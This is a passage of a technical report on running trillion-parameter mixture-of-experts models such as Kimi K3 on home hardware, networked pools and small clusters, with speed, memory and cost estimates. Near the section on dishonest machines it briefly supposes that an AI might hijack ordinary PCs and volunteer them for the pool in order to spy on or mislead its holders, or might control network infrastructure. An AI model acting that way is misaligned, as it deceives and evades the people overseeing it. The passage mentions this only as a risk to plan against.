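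They tested it on a machine with two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, 1.15 TB of memory and two RTX 5090s. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size and design as DeepSeek-V3, ran at 28 tokens per second at 4 bits, compared with 22 for KTransformers and 14 for another popular program on the same machine. DeepSeek-R1 ran at 21.5 tokens per second at its original 8 bits. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, reached 22.4 at 8 bits. Scores on two general-knowledge exams stayed within about 1.2 points of the developers' own results.

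The card and the processor take turns, so each is idle for much of the time. In each layer, the card needed about 350 microseconds and the processor about 450. Wang and colleagues had the card work on one request while the processor worked on another, which raised total output from 21.5 to 33.6 tokens per second. With six requests, total output was only slightly higher, leaving each request with less than 6 tokens per second, because every request needs its own experts from the same memory. Offloading therefore suits a household much better than an office. In *MoE-CAP*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1 TB/s of bandwidth to take ten steps per second for one user, and 13.7 TB/s for a thousand users at once.

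It also helps less as models become sparser, because it speeds up only the experts. The experts account for 55% of what the machine reads per token in DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits, but only 19% in K3 as released. Even if K3's experts took no time, the machine would still have to read the other 111 GB per token, or less if the holders compress it.

### Keeping useful experts close

If a few experts were used much more often than the rest, the machine could keep them in the graphics card's memory. KTransformers offers this option and reports a total of 88 tokens per second for eight simultaneous requests to DeepSeek-R1. But that machine had eight data-center cards with 384 GB in total, enough to hold more than half the model. After loading K3's always-used weights at 4 bits, two RTX 5090s would have about 40 GB left, enough for less than 3% of the experts. Moonshot trained K3 to use its experts about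 equally, so keeping some on the cards would reduce the reading by little more than 3%.

The machine can also keep the most recently used experts in memory, in case the next token needs them. This matters most when the experts are on disk. *WARP*, the current version of Bambini's program, runs K3 on a 64 GB MacBook Pro. It keeps 27 GB of always-used weights in memory and reads the experts, compressed to 3 bits, from the internal SSD. Each token needs about 17 GB of experts.

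Bambini found that a cache smaller than 17 GB was almost useless, because the program had to discard each expert before the next token could use it. A later version also predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them early. In that version, 36% of the experts were already in memory with a 17 GB cache and 29% with a 3 GB cache, and the program ran only about 10% slower with the smaller cache. With a 23 GB cache, the program found more experts in its cache, but the speed fell from 0.63 tokens per second to less than 0.1 because the laptop had run short of memory and was moving the cached experts in and out of storage.

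Consecutive tokens share fewer experts when a model has many small ones. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for K3, the program's developers wrote that consecutive tokens shared about a third of their experts in a smaller Kimi model with 48 billion parameters. They expected less overlap in K3, which has 896 experts.

A cruder method is to use fewer experts. With 8 per layer instead of 16, K3 sped up from 0.59 to 0.89 tokens per second on the MacBook and continued the test prompts in the same way. With 4 experts, it reached 1.06 tokens per second but stopped following the prompt within a few tokens. The test used only a few short prompts, so it is weak evidence that 8 experts would be enough for difficult work.

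### Guessing tokens ahead

Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses tokens ahead, works very well on data-center chips. LMSYS used its own draft model to raise K3's speed for one user from 113 to 423 tokens per second. K3's files don't include a draft model, but according to vLLM, the company Inferact has trained one and released it for free.

Offloading removes most of this advantage. Checking eight tokens at once saves time mainly because the machine reads the always-used weights once instead of eight times, but offloading already keeps those weights on a fast card. The experts remain in slower memory, and if they were chosen at random, eight tokens would need 194 GB of them, compared with 26 GB for one token.

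A server with 576 GB/s of memory bandwidth and two RTX 5090s that hold K3's always-used weights at 8 bits can generate at most about 13 tokens per second without a draft model. With a draft model, each pass takes nearly five times as long and produces about 2.7 tokens of ordinary chat or 4.7 of code. The maximum speed therefore falls to 7 tokens per second for chat and stays at about 13 for code.

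With real text, the MacBook program's developers found that processing 16 prompt tokens together cut the reading of experts by a factor of 2.35, far more than if experts were chosen at random. A draft model that guesses only one or two tokens ahead might therefore help a little. One hobbyist on Moonshot's page expected a draft model to triple the speed of an old server with two graphics cards, from 10 to 30 tokens per second, but didn't name the large model or describe a test.

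### Speeds people have measured

Apart from the tests by Wang and colleagues, most results are enthusiasts' reports from their own machines. *WARP* is among the better documented because its program, settings and failed experiments are all public.

The two reports of K3 on home workstations are much less detailed. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* summarizes a user's account of running it at 0.23 tokens per second on a Threadripper PRO workstation with 512 GB of memory and two RTX 6000 cards. The user ran it with llama.cpp, a free program for running models at home, whose support for K3 was unfinished. The summary doesn't give the precision. If the user ran the full model, more than half of it would have been on disk, and each token would have required reading 14 to 16 GB from there. At 0.23 tokens per second, that is 3 to 4 GB/s, a plausible speed for an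 SSD when the reads are scattered.

Another user got about 4 tokens per second, according to Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second*. That machine had 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090s, and the user had compressed K3 to about 2 bits. Unsloth says its largest 2-bit version needs 880 GB of memory, and this machine has just enough, about 890 GB in the same units. Fitting the model into memory probably explains most of the 17-fold difference between the two workstations. The standard speed test crashed, so the 4 tokens per second is only what the user saw during ordinary use.

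The cheapest way to get a lot of memory may be Optane, a discontinued Intel product that fits into memory slots but is slower than ordinary memory. In May 2026 the Reddit user APFrisco posted a guide to running Kimi K2.5 on a Xeon workstation with 768 GB of second-hand Optane and an RTX 3060, a modest gaming card. APFrisco measured about 4 tokens per second on this one machine. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* repeats that figure, and nobody seems to have published an independent test.

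Unsloth reported running K3 at 36 tokens per second on four B200s in a post promoting its own 1-bit file. It gave the model a single prompt, which asked for an animation of a bursting aquarium. B200s are data-center chips, and the whole compressed model fits in the memory of four of them, so no offloading was needed.

*Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5* describes a more ordinary server with one EPYC 9175F processor and 768 GB of memory. The server ran Kimi K2.5 at a steady 10 to 13 tokens per second and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 14 to 15. *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference*, about the same machine, says its tests did not use the graphics card.

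| Hardware | Price | Model | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Ceiling | Input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, 64 GB, experts on SSD | a few thousand dollars | Kimi K3 | 3 | 0.45–0.62 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| Threadripper PRO, 512 GB, two RTX 6000s | memory $8,000–16,000 | Kimi K3 | unknown | 0.23 | – | – |
| Home server, 768 GB, two RTX 5090s | memory $12,000–24,000 | Kimi K3 | about 2.5 | about 4 | 18 | 50–70 |
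| Four B200s | over $185,000 | Kimi K3 | 1.7 | 36 | 110 | – |
| Xeon, 768 GB Optane, RTX 3060 | low, second-hand | Kimi K2.5 | unknown | about 4 | 3.6 | – |
| EPYC 9175F, 768 GB | memory $12,000–24,000 | Kimi K2.5 | 4.3 | 10–13 | 35 | – |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | over $10,000 | Kimi K2.6 | 2.6 | 20–35 (estimate) | 65 | – |
| Two EPYC 9355s, 1.15 TB, two RTX 5090s | memory $18,000–36,000 | Kimi K2 | 8 | 22.4 | 43 | – |
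| Same machine | | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 21.5 | 39 | 1,200–1,800 |
| Same machine | | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8 | 28 | 64 | – |

Few of these sources give a price, and memory is now the main cost of most of the machines. Wang and colleagues put ordinary server memory at about $3 per GB. In a thread on Moonshot AI's page, a user proposed a second-hand K3 server for $6,000 to $9,000, and others replied that this was impossible. One of them put new memory at about $1,000 for 32 GB, and another had seen used 128 GB modules for around $2,000. The table uses the range between these last two prices, $16 to $31 per GB, and leaves out processors and graphics cards. The B200 figure assumes that a B200 costs at least as much as an H200 in the servers Featherless priced.

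### How close the machines come to their ceilings

The ceilings in the table come from the formula for time per token. For each token at 8 bits, DeepSeek-R1 reads 20.4 GB of expert weights from memory that Wang and colleagues rate at 1,228 GB/s, which takes 17 milliseconds. Reading the other 16.6 GB from the graphics card's memory takes another 9 milliseconds. The total of 26 milliseconds per token gives a ceiling of 39 tokens per second, and the machine reached 55% of that.

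Compressing the model to 4.8 bits raised its theoretical maximum speed by about two thirds but its measured speed by less than a third. Smaller weights take less time to read, but the graphics card and the processor still have to pass work to each other twice in almost every layer. Compression will usually speed up a model by less than the reduction in file size suggests.

The home server that ran K3 at about 4 tokens per second did much worse, reaching less than a quarter of its ceiling. That ceiling assumes that the server's memory has twelve channels, which would give 576 GB/s, and that the cards held the always-used weights at 8 bits. The user ran a custom version of llama.cpp, and better software could probably help a lot. On the machine that Wang and colleagues used, the fastest program ran DeepSeek-R1 twice as fast as the slowest one named above.

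Unsloth's four B200s reached about a third of their ceiling. That ceiling assumes the chips work one after another, each on its own layers, as is common in software made for home use. If all four could read at the same time, the ceiling would be four times higher.

On the MacBook, the SSD has to supply about 10 GB per token beyond what the cache holds. Reading that takes 0.8 seconds, which limits the laptop to 1.2 tokens per second. It reached about half that speed because it also has to do the arithmetic and can't fully overlap it with the reading. Better software had already helped here too, as the first release ran at only 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second.

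The Optane workstation ran slightly faster than the ceiling set by its Optane read speed. Its six Optane modules read about 40 GB/s in total, and Kimi K2.5 needs around 11 GB of experts per token if the user ran it at 4 bits. The workstation also had 192 GB of ordinary memory, which probably held many of the recently used experts. A smaller model file, with fewer than 4 bits per weight, would explain the result equally well.

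A Mac's processor and graphics cores share one pool of memory, which they can read at 1.2 TB/s. Unsloth's *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF* offers a 340 GB version of Kimi K2.6, a model the size of K2.5. It fits on a 512 GB Mac Studio but not on a 256 GB one, and the full-precision version fits on neither. Each token requires reading about 18 GB, assuming 8 bits for the always-used weights, so the Mac could generate at most around 65 tokens per second. The estimate in the table assumes the Mac would reach a third to a half of that speed, like most of the other machines. Unsloth advertises more than 40 tokens per second for this file but doesn't say on what hardware.

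### Why reading can take longer than writing

A programming agent reads far more text than it writes. In the sessions that SemiAnalysis used, it typically read 142,000 tokens for every 444 it wrote. The home server that runs K3 at 4 output tokens per second processes input at 50 to 70 tokens per second, so it would need about 40 minutes to read 142,000 tokens and then less than two minutes to write 444.

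Offloading makes reading long inputs slow because the CPU runs the experts. A long input contains enough tokens to use practically every expert, and each expert has many tokens to process. Speed is then limited by arithmetic, which CPUs do more slowly than GPUs, rather than by memory bandwidth. According to Wang and colleagues, the CPU is already saturated at an input of about 512 tokens. They estimate that KTransformers would take around 100 seconds to read 32,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3.

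For long inputs, their program therefore runs the experts on the graphics card instead of the CPU. It copies all of a layer's experts to the card over PCIe, and the card applies them to the whole input while the next layer's experts are being copied. Copying DeepSeek's 671 GB takes about 10 seconds regardless of input length, so the program leaves inputs of up to 4,000 tokens to the CPU. Longer inputs spread the copying time over more tokens. One RTX 5090 processed up to 1,200 tokens per second, enough for 32,000 tokens in under 30 seconds, and two cards together processed 1,800 tokens per second.

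The same method should work for K3, but copying its 1.45 TB of experts would take at least 23 seconds per pass. The holders would also need either more than 1.5 TB of memory to store the full model or a compressed version of it.

Speed also falls as the text gets longer. In *Benchmarks :)*, sousekd tested a large model with DeepSeek's type of attention on one EPYC 9355 CPU and one RTX 5090 GPU, adding 8,192 tokens of input at a time. By the fourth round, input processing had slowed from 447 to 280 tokens per second, but output generation only from 17 to 15.

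On the MacBook, processing a prompt is hardly faster than generating text. The program's first version processed prompts at 0.47 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token prompt would take 35 minutes. *WARP* also accepts images, but an 896-by-896-pixel image counts as 256 tokens and takes about 12 minutes.

If the home server had saved the results for 95% of those 142,000 tokens, it would need only about two minutes to process the rest. People who use offloading can therefore save time by continuing one long conversation where possible.

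### What a household, a firm and a university could run

A household with a good gaming PC would usually be better off running a model that fits on the graphics card, such as Qwen3.8-27B, than streaming a trillion-parameter model from disk. Streaming K3 from an SSD produces about 50,000 tokens a day if the computer does nothing else, which could be worthwhile for a few hard questions with short prompts.

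With about $2,000, the household could buy an old server. A user in the thread about second-hand machines describes buying parts in China to build servers for about $2,200 each, with two Xeon processors and 256 GB of older DDR4 memory. One server ran a 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, processing input at 50 tokens per second and generating output at 15. Others in the thread asked where to find such prices. V4 Flash has only 284 billion parameters, but it is a recent and capable model.

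A household that could afford a 512 GB Mac Studio could run Kimi K2.6 on it at a comfortable speed. The only version of K3 that fits is the 466 GB one, which has lost a lot of accuracy. Estimated by the same method as before, it would run at perhaps 6 to 8 tokens per second. Featherless considers the 861 GB version the smallest that still behaves like K3, but it sells access to the full model, so it has a reason to judge smaller versions strictly.

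A small firm could build the machine that Wang and colleagues used and run Kimi K2 at 8 bits. It would generate about 22 tokens per second for one person, or about 16 each for two, and read long documents in under a minute. With 64 GB memory modules instead of 48 GB ones, the same design would hold all of K3's experts without further compression. The memory would cost roughly $24,000 to $48,000. With the always-used weights at 8 bits, the maximum speed would be about 19 tokens per second, so a reasonable guess for the real speed is 6 to 10, once someone had adapted the software to K3. A firm willing to spend $80,000 or more could instead buy a finished machine, NVIDIA's DGX Station, which Unsloth lists as able to run its compressed version of K3.

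Many universities already own servers with eight data-center chips, which don't need offloading. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for Kimi K2.6 at full precision, which needs about 610 GB. Eight H200s can hold the 861 GB version of K3. For the complete model, vLLM recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Going by Umans' tests, a department with one such server could run the full K3 for 16 people at once, at nearly 40 tokens per second each. The best home machine in the table runs a compressed copy for one person at 4 tokens per second.

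## Joining many small machines over a network

People whose computers are each too small for K3 could run it by splitting the model across their machines. Twenty gaming cards with 32 GB each have 640 GB in total, slightly more than the 594 GB of K3's smallest standard version. How well this works depends mostly on the delay between the machines and how often they wait for each other.

### Two ways to split a model

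In pipeline splitting, each machine holds several consecutive layers. It runs a token through them and sends the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the machine with the next layers. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, this list takes up only 24 KB, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023). Only one machine works on a given token at any moment, so extra machines add memory but don't make a single copy faster.

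In tensor splitting, every machine holds a slice of every layer, and all the machines work on the same token at once. Servers with eight linked chips divide K3 this way. Each machine reads only its own share of the weights, but the machines have to combine their partial results several times per layer. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer for a model spread over many chips, two in the attention step and two in the step after it. With only a few chips, two exchanges per layer can be enough.

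### K3 on twenty gaming cards

Suppose the twenty cards are in homes around one country and a message between any two of them takes 30 milliseconds. For each token, the delays alone add up to:

pipeline: 20 messages × 0.03 s = 0.6 s

tensor: 93 layers × 4 exchanges × 0.03 s = 11.2 s

The pipeline's last message returns the finished token to the first machine, which needs it to start the next token. The tensor figure is optimistic because it assumes that every machine can send its part to all the others in a single trip. A common method passes the parts around a ring twice, which takes 38 trips for twenty machines. With this method, one token would take about seven minutes.

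Reading the weights adds little to the time per token. Each token uses about 65 GB of this version's weights if the always-used ones are stored at 8 bits, and the cards can read that in 0.04 seconds. The pipeline would write about 1.6 tokens per second, less than half the 4 tokens per second that the home server reached with K3.

A single request leaves nineteen of the twenty cards idle, so the pipeline can work on many others at the same time, up to the limit set by memory. Five of K3's layers take up nearly 32 GB, which leaves almost no room on a card for a cache, so the holders would need 24 cards with up to four layers each. That would leave about 170 GB in total for caches, enough for around 50 copies with 100,000 tokens of text each. Each copy would write only 1.3 tokens per second, but together they would write about 65, or 5.6 million tokens a day. Pooling therefore suits many separate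 overnight tasks much better than one urgent question.

Long inputs are slow to send even in a pipeline. At 24 KB per token, a 142,000-token input, typical of a programming session, requires sending 3.5 GB over every link. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, each transfer takes nearly eight minutes, or nearly four if the machines send the numbers at 8 bits, as Borzunov and colleagues did.

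### Petals

Borzunov and colleagues built the first well-known system of this kind, a volunteer network that runs large models over the internet. *Petals* (2022) describes how the user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers. Each server keeps the cache for its own layers during the session. The user's computer converts tokens into numbers and back, using less than 3% of the model's weights.

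They tested Petals on BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token. In most of the tests, they controlled the network's bandwidth and delay:

| Machines | Users | Bandwidth | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second, each user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three A100s | 1 | 1 Gbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Three A100s | 1 | 100 Mbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.66 | 1.66 |
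| Three A100s | 1 | 100 Mbit/s | 100 ms | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Ten RTX 3090s | 1 | 1 Gbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Ten RTX 3090s | 10 | 1 Gbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.17 | 11.7 |
| Ten RTX 3090s | 10 | 100 Mbit/s | 100 ms | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 14 mixed servers, Europe and North America | 1 | 100–1,000 Mbit/s | real internet | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth slowed a single user by only 3%, while a longer delay slowed them by a quarter. On the same ten gaming cards, ten users together got seven times as much output as one user.

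Petals was also about ten times as fast as offloading on the same hardware, but that advantage probably doesn't carry over to K3. The offloading method tested copied all of BLOOM to the graphics card for every token, which current programs avoid. Someone who can afford enough memory for K3 would usually run it faster alone.

### Later systems for the open internet

Later work has concentrated on which machine should hold which layers. Every extra machine in the chain adds a delay, so in *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build each chain from as few machines as possible and use the remaining cards for more chains. They ran Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on seven gaming cards in separate data centers about 10 ms apart. Their system handled 1.58 times as many requests as an earlier one on average, and up to 3.6 times as many. These connections were good, and a home network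 would do worse.

The same principle favors a few large machines for K3. Two 512 GB Mac Studios in different cities could together hold the 861 GB version. With only two 30 ms messages per token, they could write at most about 8 tokens per second. This version is also much closer to the original model than the smaller one on the gaming cards.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, processing 32 requests together. Sending each result to the next machine took 58 ms, and the network accounted for 57% of the total time.

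The paper's own system, BloomBee, reduces this communication delay in two main ways. It divides the 32 requests into smaller groups, so a card can compute one group while another is being sent. It also compresses the numbers without changing them, which cut each message from 416 to 313 KB. On links of 20 megabits per second, the two methods together raised output by 76%, to 67 tokens per second in total, or about 2 per request.

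Guessing tokens ahead with a draft model needs fewer trips through the chain but makes each message larger. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth above which it pays off. If computing time is negligible, the formula is

break-even bandwidth = requests × (tokens checked − tokens kept) × bytes per token ÷ ((tokens kept − 1) × delay)

When guessing ahead checks 8 tokens and keeps 2.7 of them, at 24 KB per token and with a 30 ms delay, one user needs only about 20 megabits per second. Thirty-two users need about 650 megabits per second, an upload speed few homes have. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 requests, guessing ahead was the best choice only on a 45-gigabit data-center network. For a single user of the twenty cards at 60 megabits per second, guessing ahead would cut the time per token from about 0.7 to 0.45 seconds.

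### Desktops linked by cable

Cables within a room shorten the delays enough for tensor splitting to work. In late 2025, Apple added RDMA to Thunderbolt 5, which lets one Mac access another's memory without going through the usual network software. In Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, four Macs ran Kimi K2 at 5 tokens per second over an ordinary connection and at 25 with RDMA. The time per token fell from 200 to 40 ms, so the slower connection had accounted for at least four fifths of the original time.

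Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested a similar cluster of Macs that cost just under $40,000. According to daily.dev's summary, the cluster reached more than 30 tokens per second on models with a trillion parameters, but the early software had stability problems.

K3 also runs on such a cluster. MindStudio, a software company, describes four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, with six cables connecting each machine directly to every other. The cluster held an 817 GB version of K3 with all its experts, processed input at 238 tokens per second and generated output at 14.7 tokens per second. That is more than three times as fast as the best home server for K3, and the cluster would read a 142,000-token input in ten minutes instead of 40.

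Even with two exchanges per layer, K3 needs 186 exchanges per token. At 14.7 tokens per second, each exchange has to take less than 0.4 ms, about an eightieth of the 30 ms delay between homes.

These clusters can't grow much. Tensor splitting divides the model's dimensions evenly, so according to MindStudio it can use two, four or eight machines, but three would not work. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* notes that there is no Thunderbolt switch, the box that would let many machines share a network. Geerling's limit was four Macs. Each added machine also brings a smaller gain. Daniliants's *exo*, notes on a popular program for joining Macs, gives a speedup of 1.8 times on two machines and 3.2 times on four. Hugging Face's *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios*, a user's guide, reports that getting two Macs to work together took many hours and several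 reboots.

The holders could do something similar by moving all their gaming cards into one building. Over an ordinary office network with a delay of half a millisecond, the twenty-card pipeline would lose only 0.01 seconds per token to delays, and its maximum speed would rise from 1.6 to about 20 tokens per second. No software improvement would help as much, although the building would need enough electricity and cooling for twenty gaming PCs.

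### Uneven machines and machines that drop out

A pool of volunteers will have all kinds of hardware. The 14 servers in the Petals test had five kinds of graphics card. BloomBee gives weaker cards fewer layers and leaves out a machine if its connection would slow the chain more than its memory helps. Machines can also do different jobs. In a pair Willison describes, NVIDIA's DGX Spark processes the input because it is faster at arithmetic, then sends the cache to a Mac Studio, which writes the answer because it has more memory bandwidth.

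Dropouts are harder to deal with. If each of 24 machines goes offline once a day, the chain breaks about once an hour. A copy that writes 1.3 tokens per second produces fewer than 5,000 tokens in that time. Each break also loses the part of the cache stored on the machine that went offline.

In Petals, the user's computer therefore keeps everything it sends to each server. If a server disappears, the computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the saved inputs, which the new server uses to rebuild the cache. Borzunov and colleagues compared this method with restarting generation, using a small version of BLOOM and simulated failures. When one message in a thousand failed, Petals generated 1,024 tokens at 7.8 tokens per second, compared with 0.5 for restarting. With no failures, Petals was about a third slower than restarting, which they attribute to its less mature code.

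Recovery would still be slow with K3, because resending 100,000 tokens of saved inputs takes about five minutes at 60 megabits per second. The replacement machine must also already have the right layers. *RL Post-Training on Macs*, by Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, puts the global median download speed at roughly 100 megabits per second. At that speed, the machine would take more than half an hour to download its 25 GB of K3. A dependable pool would need at least two machines for every group of layers, which brings the total closer to 50 cards than 24.

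### Dishonest machines and the network itself

One machine that returns wrong numbers can spoil every answer that passes through it. In Petals, each server can send its results to both the next server and the user's computer, and the two can compare checksums to confirm they received the same data. This catches damaged messages but not a server that miscalculates and sends the same wrong result to both. The holders could run each group of layers on two machines and compare the results, but that would halve the pool's output.

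Borzunov and colleagues also name privacy as a limitation, because other people's machines process the user's data. This matters more here than in a research project, because an AI that wanted to spy on the holders or mislead them could take over some ordinary PCs and volunteer them for the pool. A pool run by a few dozen people who know each other would be safer than an open network but would have far fewer machines.

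All of this also assumes that the internet works and that the AI doesn't control the parts the holders need. A pool spread over a country stops when its connections fail, even if every machine has power, while four linked Macs in one room would keep running.

### Training over the internet

Several groups have trained models over the internet, mostly using cryptocurrency networks that pay people for computing. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest such run by total computation. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth as much as Kimi K2 and roughly a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

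Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with this kind of model in 2023 or 2024.

About 20 participants trained the model at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips and a complete copy of the model. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then calculated how much each weight had changed. It sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, at 2 bits each plus their positions, and carried the rest over to the next round. This shrank the message from 288 GB to about 2 GB. All participants then averaged the changes they had received and continued from the same new weights.

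The organizers didn't have to trust the participants. A program tested a sample of the participants' changes by applying each one to the model and checking whether the model's predictions improved. It penalized participants whose changes helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, since that suggested they had copied someone else. It also scaled down unusually large changes so that no one could dominate the average.

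Other runs trained larger models but used less computation. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a model with 100 billion parameters that trained as a pipeline of 16 stages, at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place. Training stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, so it used about 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B. An open launch of the same system in June 2025 had collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a test of a model with 176 billion parameters on four machines.

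In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described an even bigger plan by the network that had hosted Covenant-72B. Nobody seems to have reported such a run since, but in August the network produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion parameters.

Most of this hardware would be out of the holders' reach. Orion's 48 chips were in five data centers, and eight B200s are data-center equipment even when they are housed elsewhere. The best evidence for training on ordinary hardware is *Agora* (2026), in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the run was 63% as efficient as a centralized one. But the run used almost 20,000 times less computation than Grok 4.

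Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the networks would have to gather an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

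### Why running a model needs less from the network

Long network delays are worse for inference than for training, while low bandwidth is much worse for training. Each participant in training has to send changes to the whole model, about 2 GB even after heavy compression, but only once every 30 steps, so a delay of 30 ms makes no difference. A pipeline that generates text sends only about 24 KB at a time but has to wait for every message.

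Inference can also do without most of this traffic, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data while they run. In Pluralis's system, Macs on home internet connections generate text for a training program without connecting to each other. If two groups of holders each have a machine large enough for the whole model, they have no reason to join the machines into one pipeline. They can run separate copies and exchange the finished text, which is about 200 bytes per second at 50 tokens per second.

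## How much output useful work needs

Home and pooled machines run K3 at speeds from one token every few seconds to about fifteen per second. The work the holders could do at those speeds depends on how many tokens each task takes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that a programming agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a typical chat about code.

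### Tokens per task

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software bugs, four times each. In each round of work, a programming agent calls a tool and gets back the result. The software then sends the model the whole conversation so far, so a file that the agent opens in round 5 counts as input again in every later round. By the end of a task, the total input runs into the millions of tokens, almost all of it text the model has already processed. With the KV cache, this repeated input takes little compute. Most of the time goes to processing new input and generating output.

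Office work takes similar amounts of output. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes 91 tasks in which an agent searches hundreds of files, emails and chat messages to produce something like a financial model or a board presentation. On these tasks, Moonshot AI's K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens per task over 83 rounds, nearly three times as many tokens as K2.6.

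The published results don't include how many input tokens K3 read, but the cost gives a rough idea. Each task cost $10.57 at Moonshot's prices, with $1.80 for output and $8.77 for input. If 90% of the input came from the cache, K3 read about 15 million tokens per task, including 1.5 million uncached tokens. If 95% came from the cache, it read about 20 million, including 1 million uncached tokens.

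Long programming tasks use about the same number of tokens. A DeepSWE task takes 150 rounds on average. If each were like the typical round in SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions, the task would use 21 million input tokens and 67,000 output tokens. If the server can reuse 95% of the input, about 1.1 million tokens are new.

Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in coding, science and office work. Token use also varies a great deal between models at the same setting. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable got the same score at maximum effort, but Astra wrote only about a third as many tokens.

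| Work | Model and effort | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Fable 5.1, low | about 7,000 (estimate) |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 27,000 |
| Intelligence Index | Fable 5.1, maximum | 78,000 |
| Office projects (AA-Briefcase) | Kimi K2.6 | 42,000 |
| Office projects (AA-Briefcase) | Kimi K3, maximum | 120,000 |
| Office projects (AA-Briefcase) | Fable 5 | 139,000 |
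| Long programming task | recorded sessions | 67,000 (estimate) |

The estimate for low effort divides the 78,000 tokens by 11, although the two figures come from different versions of the index.

### From speed to working time

The time an agent needs for a task is roughly:

time = new input ÷ reading speed + output ÷ writing speed + time the tools take

In a data center, the first term is small. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5 at about 91 tokens per second, with 3.1 minutes of tool use per task. At that speed, generating 139,000 tokens takes about 25 minutes, so a task takes about 28.5 minutes including tool use. On a home machine, reading takes up a significant share of the total time and tool use very little.

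The next table applies the formula to machines from the earlier sections. The last column uses K3's 120,000 tokens of output and the higher estimate of 1.5 million tokens of new input, and leaves out the tools.

| Machine running K3 | Write 1 million tokens | Read 10 million new tokens | One AA-Briefcase task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadripper workstation (0.23 tokens per second) | 50 days | unknown | 6 days plus reading |
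| MacBook Pro (0.6, reading at 0.47) | 19 days | 8 months | 39 days |
| Home server (4, reading at 60) | 69 hours | 46 hours | 15 hours |
| Four linked Mac Studios (14.7, reading at 238) | 19 hours | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Eight-chip server, one user (111, reading at 4,500) | 2.5 hours | 37 minutes | 24 minutes |

The reading speed for the eight-chip server comes from Umans' test with 16 tasks, in which a B300 server read about that many new tokens per second while also writing.

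The home server could therefore finish about eleven such tasks in a week, which is slow but still useful. The laptop would finish nine in a year. The quality of the work may be low, since even the full K3 passed only 51% of the checks on these tasks, and the home server runs a version compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight.

These times also assume that the machine keeps its cache from one round to the next. If the home server had to process all 15 million input tokens again, that alone would take almost three days. K3's design makes keeping the cache easier, because a conversation of 185,000 tokens, the average these figures imply, needs only about 5.5 GB.

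Holders would find it hard to predict how long a job will take. In Bai and colleagues' tests, which ran each bug four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' estimates of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low. The models also failed to stop early on bugs they couldn't fix. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on bugs that no model could fix than on bugs that every model fixed. Someone with one slow machine should probably set a limit for each job and check the partial results before extending it.

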